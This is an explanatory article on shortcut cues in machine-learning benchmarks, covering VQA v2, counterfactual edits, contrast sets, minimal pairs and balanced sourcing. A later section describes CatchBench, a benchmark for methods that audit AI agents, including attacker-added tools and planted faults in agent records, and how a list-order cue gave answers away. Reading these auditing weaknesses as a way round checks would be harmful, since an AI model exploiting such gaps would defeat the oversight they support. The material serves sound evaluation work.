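A benchmark's makers can keep an item that a cue gives away and add a similar item where the same cue leads to the wrong answer. The second version of the VQA dataset, published in 2017, did this for questions about pictures. For most questions, people chose a similar second picture for which the answer was different. If the question was "Who is wearing glasses?", one picture might show a man wearing them and the other a woman. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer to both and gets at least one wrong. Leading models of the time did significantly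 worse on this version than on the original.

This weakened the link between question and answer, but the later search for shortcuts in this version, VQA v2, showed that the link remained. Each question has two different answers, but some answers are still more common than others across similar questions. The extra pictures also did not remove cues that combine the question with the picture.

Counterfactual edits can reduce shortcuts in text datasets. In 2020 Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while changing as little as possible. For SNLI, workers edited one sentence in each pair to change the label. Classifiers trained only on the originals often failed on the edited versions, and vice versa. Training on both largely solved the problem, because words such as those naming a film's genre then appeared equally often with each label.

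Contrast sets are similar, but they are used only for testing. Also in 2020, Matt Gardner and his co-authors had experts make small, meaningful changes to test items from ten existing datasets, usually so that the right answer changed. Models scored lower on the changed items than on the originals, by up to about 25% on some datasets. A drop of that size suggests that the ordinary test scores were too high, though the edited items may also be harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

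Rewriting items keeps the benchmark large, but someone has to check the new labels, and the new text can contain new cues. A round of corrections may not remove them all, as Wu and Wei found with the pairs of requests that Claude wrote. This is partly why both Namjoo and colleagues and Brown and colleagues preferred deletion, which leaves only items that someone has already checked.

Even careful rewriting may leave shortcuts in a benchmark. The six surface features predicted the labels of VitaminC, a fact-checking benchmark built from contrasting revisions, almost as well as those of FEVER, an older benchmark for the same task. Balancing every combination of words would remove all such cues, but Schwartz and Stanovsky argued that it would also leave models nothing to learn.

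### Building pairs in from the start

A designer building a benchmark from scratch can make every item part of a minimal pair. Winoground, a test of whether models understand captions, pairs two captions that contain the same words in a different order and fit different pictures, so counting words can't tell the captions apart. The Hateful Memes Challenge includes harmless memes that resemble hateful ones, so that neither the picture nor the text alone is enough to identify the hateful meme.

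Pairs also allow stricter scoring. Suppose the two items in a pair have opposite labels, and a classifier can't detect the part that differs. It must give both items the same answer, so it gets exactly one of them right. Its accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, the classifier scores 0%, while random guessing scores 25%. A score below 25% therefore suggests that a model is relying on something the two items share.

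Minimal pairs protect only against cues that are the same in both halves. If the change between them has a regular form, such as an added "not", that form becomes a cue.

### Assigning format and source at random

When items differ in format or source, the designer can assign these properties independently of the label, so that knowing them doesn't help predict it.

Choosing each item's source by coin toss balances the sources across classes only on average. With two sources, 100 positives and 100 negatives, the difference between the share of positives and the share of negatives that come from the first source has a standard deviation of about 0.07. A classifier that uses only the source would therefore typically have an AUC about 0.035 away from 0.5. Taking exactly half of each class from each source is safer.

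*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) used several of these controls in a dataset about the warmth of a chatbot's tone. For each of 1,000 prompts, a language model wrote five replies, from very cold to very warm, that all had to give the same facts and advice. Because each set of five included every level of warmth, no level was more common with one model or one set of instructions than with another. The researchers also made two-option questions from the coldest and warmest replies, with the options in random order.

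Length was harder to control. They varied and restricted it while generating the replies, but the warmest reply was still longer than the coldest in 79.5% of the sets. They audited the result by sorting replies into cold, neutral and warm:

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always the most common label) | 40.0% |
| Number of words | 48.3% |
| Seven surface features, including length, punctuation and pronouns | 65.6% |
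| The words themselves | 74.3% |

A designer can randomize which model writes a reply, but not how long a cold reply naturally is. Being brief is one way of being cold, so length may be partly fair evidence. Ogasawara and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a remaining shortcut, and suggest that datasets of this kind should have to pass an audit of the answers alone before use.

### Planted errors and an order that gave the answer away

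Some benchmarks need examples that are rare in practice, such as a particular mistake by an AI agent, so their makers plant the mistake in a real record. They then know exactly where the mistake is, but planting it can leave traces. In the ALFAgent logs, for example, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped at the planted error.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *CatchBench*, a benchmark for methods that look for faults in AI agents before, during or after their work. One part contains 1,187 descriptions, drawn from six sources, of agents before they run. Each description lists the agent's task and its tools or permissions, and the method must flag any tools or permissions that the task doesn't require.

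In one source, with 340 descriptions, the program that assembled the lists always put the one necessary tool first and the attacker's tools after it. A rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest, without reading any names, finds all 510 unnecessary tools with no false alarms, for an F1 of 1.000, higher than that of any real method. The same rule isn't perfect on any of the other five sources and scores 0.446 and 0.106 on two of them, so an average over all six would have hidden the flaw.

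Shuffling the lists would remove this cue but not necessarily the others. Zhao and colleagues wrote one source themselves by adding unnecessary tools to lists of necessary ones, then shuffling the tools. The added tools are still recognisable from surface features, and a language model scored 0.972 on this source. They therefore treat high scores on both sources as information about how the data was made.

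### Five tests for planted faults

For their planted errors, Zhao and colleagues set five conditions that a dataset must meet before its scores count as evidence:

1. The fault corresponds to a documented way in which agents fail.
2. No rule based only on traces of the planting can find it easily.
3. Records with planted faults otherwise resemble clean ones.
4. The labels don't depend on any detection method. A label that records where the fault was planted meets this condition.
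5. People who check a sample agree that the faults are real, and the underlying records are accurate enough to support that judgement.

Zhao and colleagues applied these tests to two datasets of their own. The first uses 188 records of agents that successfully fixed software. Each record has links that show which earlier step a later step relied on. They either removed a link or redirected it to an outdated version of a file.

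In the clean records, a program had linked every step that used a file to the step that last touched the same file. Both kinds of planted fault break this pattern, and nothing else does. A rule that checks for the broken pattern flagged all 188 faults and none of the 188 clean records, so the dataset failed the second test.

The second dataset uses conversations in which agents help airline and retail customers. Here Zhao and colleagues changed a value that the agent had used, such as an identifier, and let the program work out the links afterwards, so that no broken pattern remained. These are the verdicts on both:

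| Test | Changed links | Changed values |
|---|---|---|
| Documented kind of failure | Pass | Undetermined |
| No traces of planting | Fail | Undetermined |
| Resembles clean records | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Independent labels | Pass | Pass |
| Checked by people | Not met | Not met |

Zhao and colleagues checked the second dataset for traces of editing with six rules, which look for signs such as an oddly formatted value or an unusual position. All six did about as well as guessing, but a rule that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would have found a trace that was there. To check this, Zhao and colleagues planted obvious traces. They had shown that three of the rules could detect them but had not yet shown it for the other three, so they left the verdict as "undetermined".

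One of the two planned faults was also too rare to use. An agent could have used an outdated value in only 16 places, across six of the 660 conversations.

Neither dataset met all five conditions. Zhao and colleagues published both only to show how detection methods respond to a known change, and they do not treat the scores as evidence of how well a method finds real faults.

### What the authors of a benchmark should publish

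Who made the labels can matter as much as how the items were made. For three of the sources in *CatchBench*, two language models decided which tools were unnecessary. When Zhao and colleagues scored these two models as if they were auditing methods, the models' F1 scores were 0.824 and 0.955, compared with 0.703 for a third model that had not helped label the data. Part of the gap is automatic, because a tool counted as unnecessary only if both labelling models had said so, and therefore neither could miss one. A reader who saw only the scores would think the two labelling models were much better at the task.

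Benchmark authors should therefore publish:

- the intended signal, and any predictive cues they regard as fair evidence
- the source of every item, and the person, program or model that wrote it and chose its label
- which items are related, so that others can keep them together when they split the data
- the scores of simple audit classifiers, with confidence intervals and the score for ignoring the input, for each source as well as overall
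- the list of cues they tested, including those that predicted nothing, and evidence that each test could have found a cue
- the items they deleted or rewrote, the rule they followed, and the models they used as filters
- human accuracy and the level of agreement between annotators on the final version
- the code for the audit and the models' answers to each item, so that others can repeat the analysis when stronger classifiers appear
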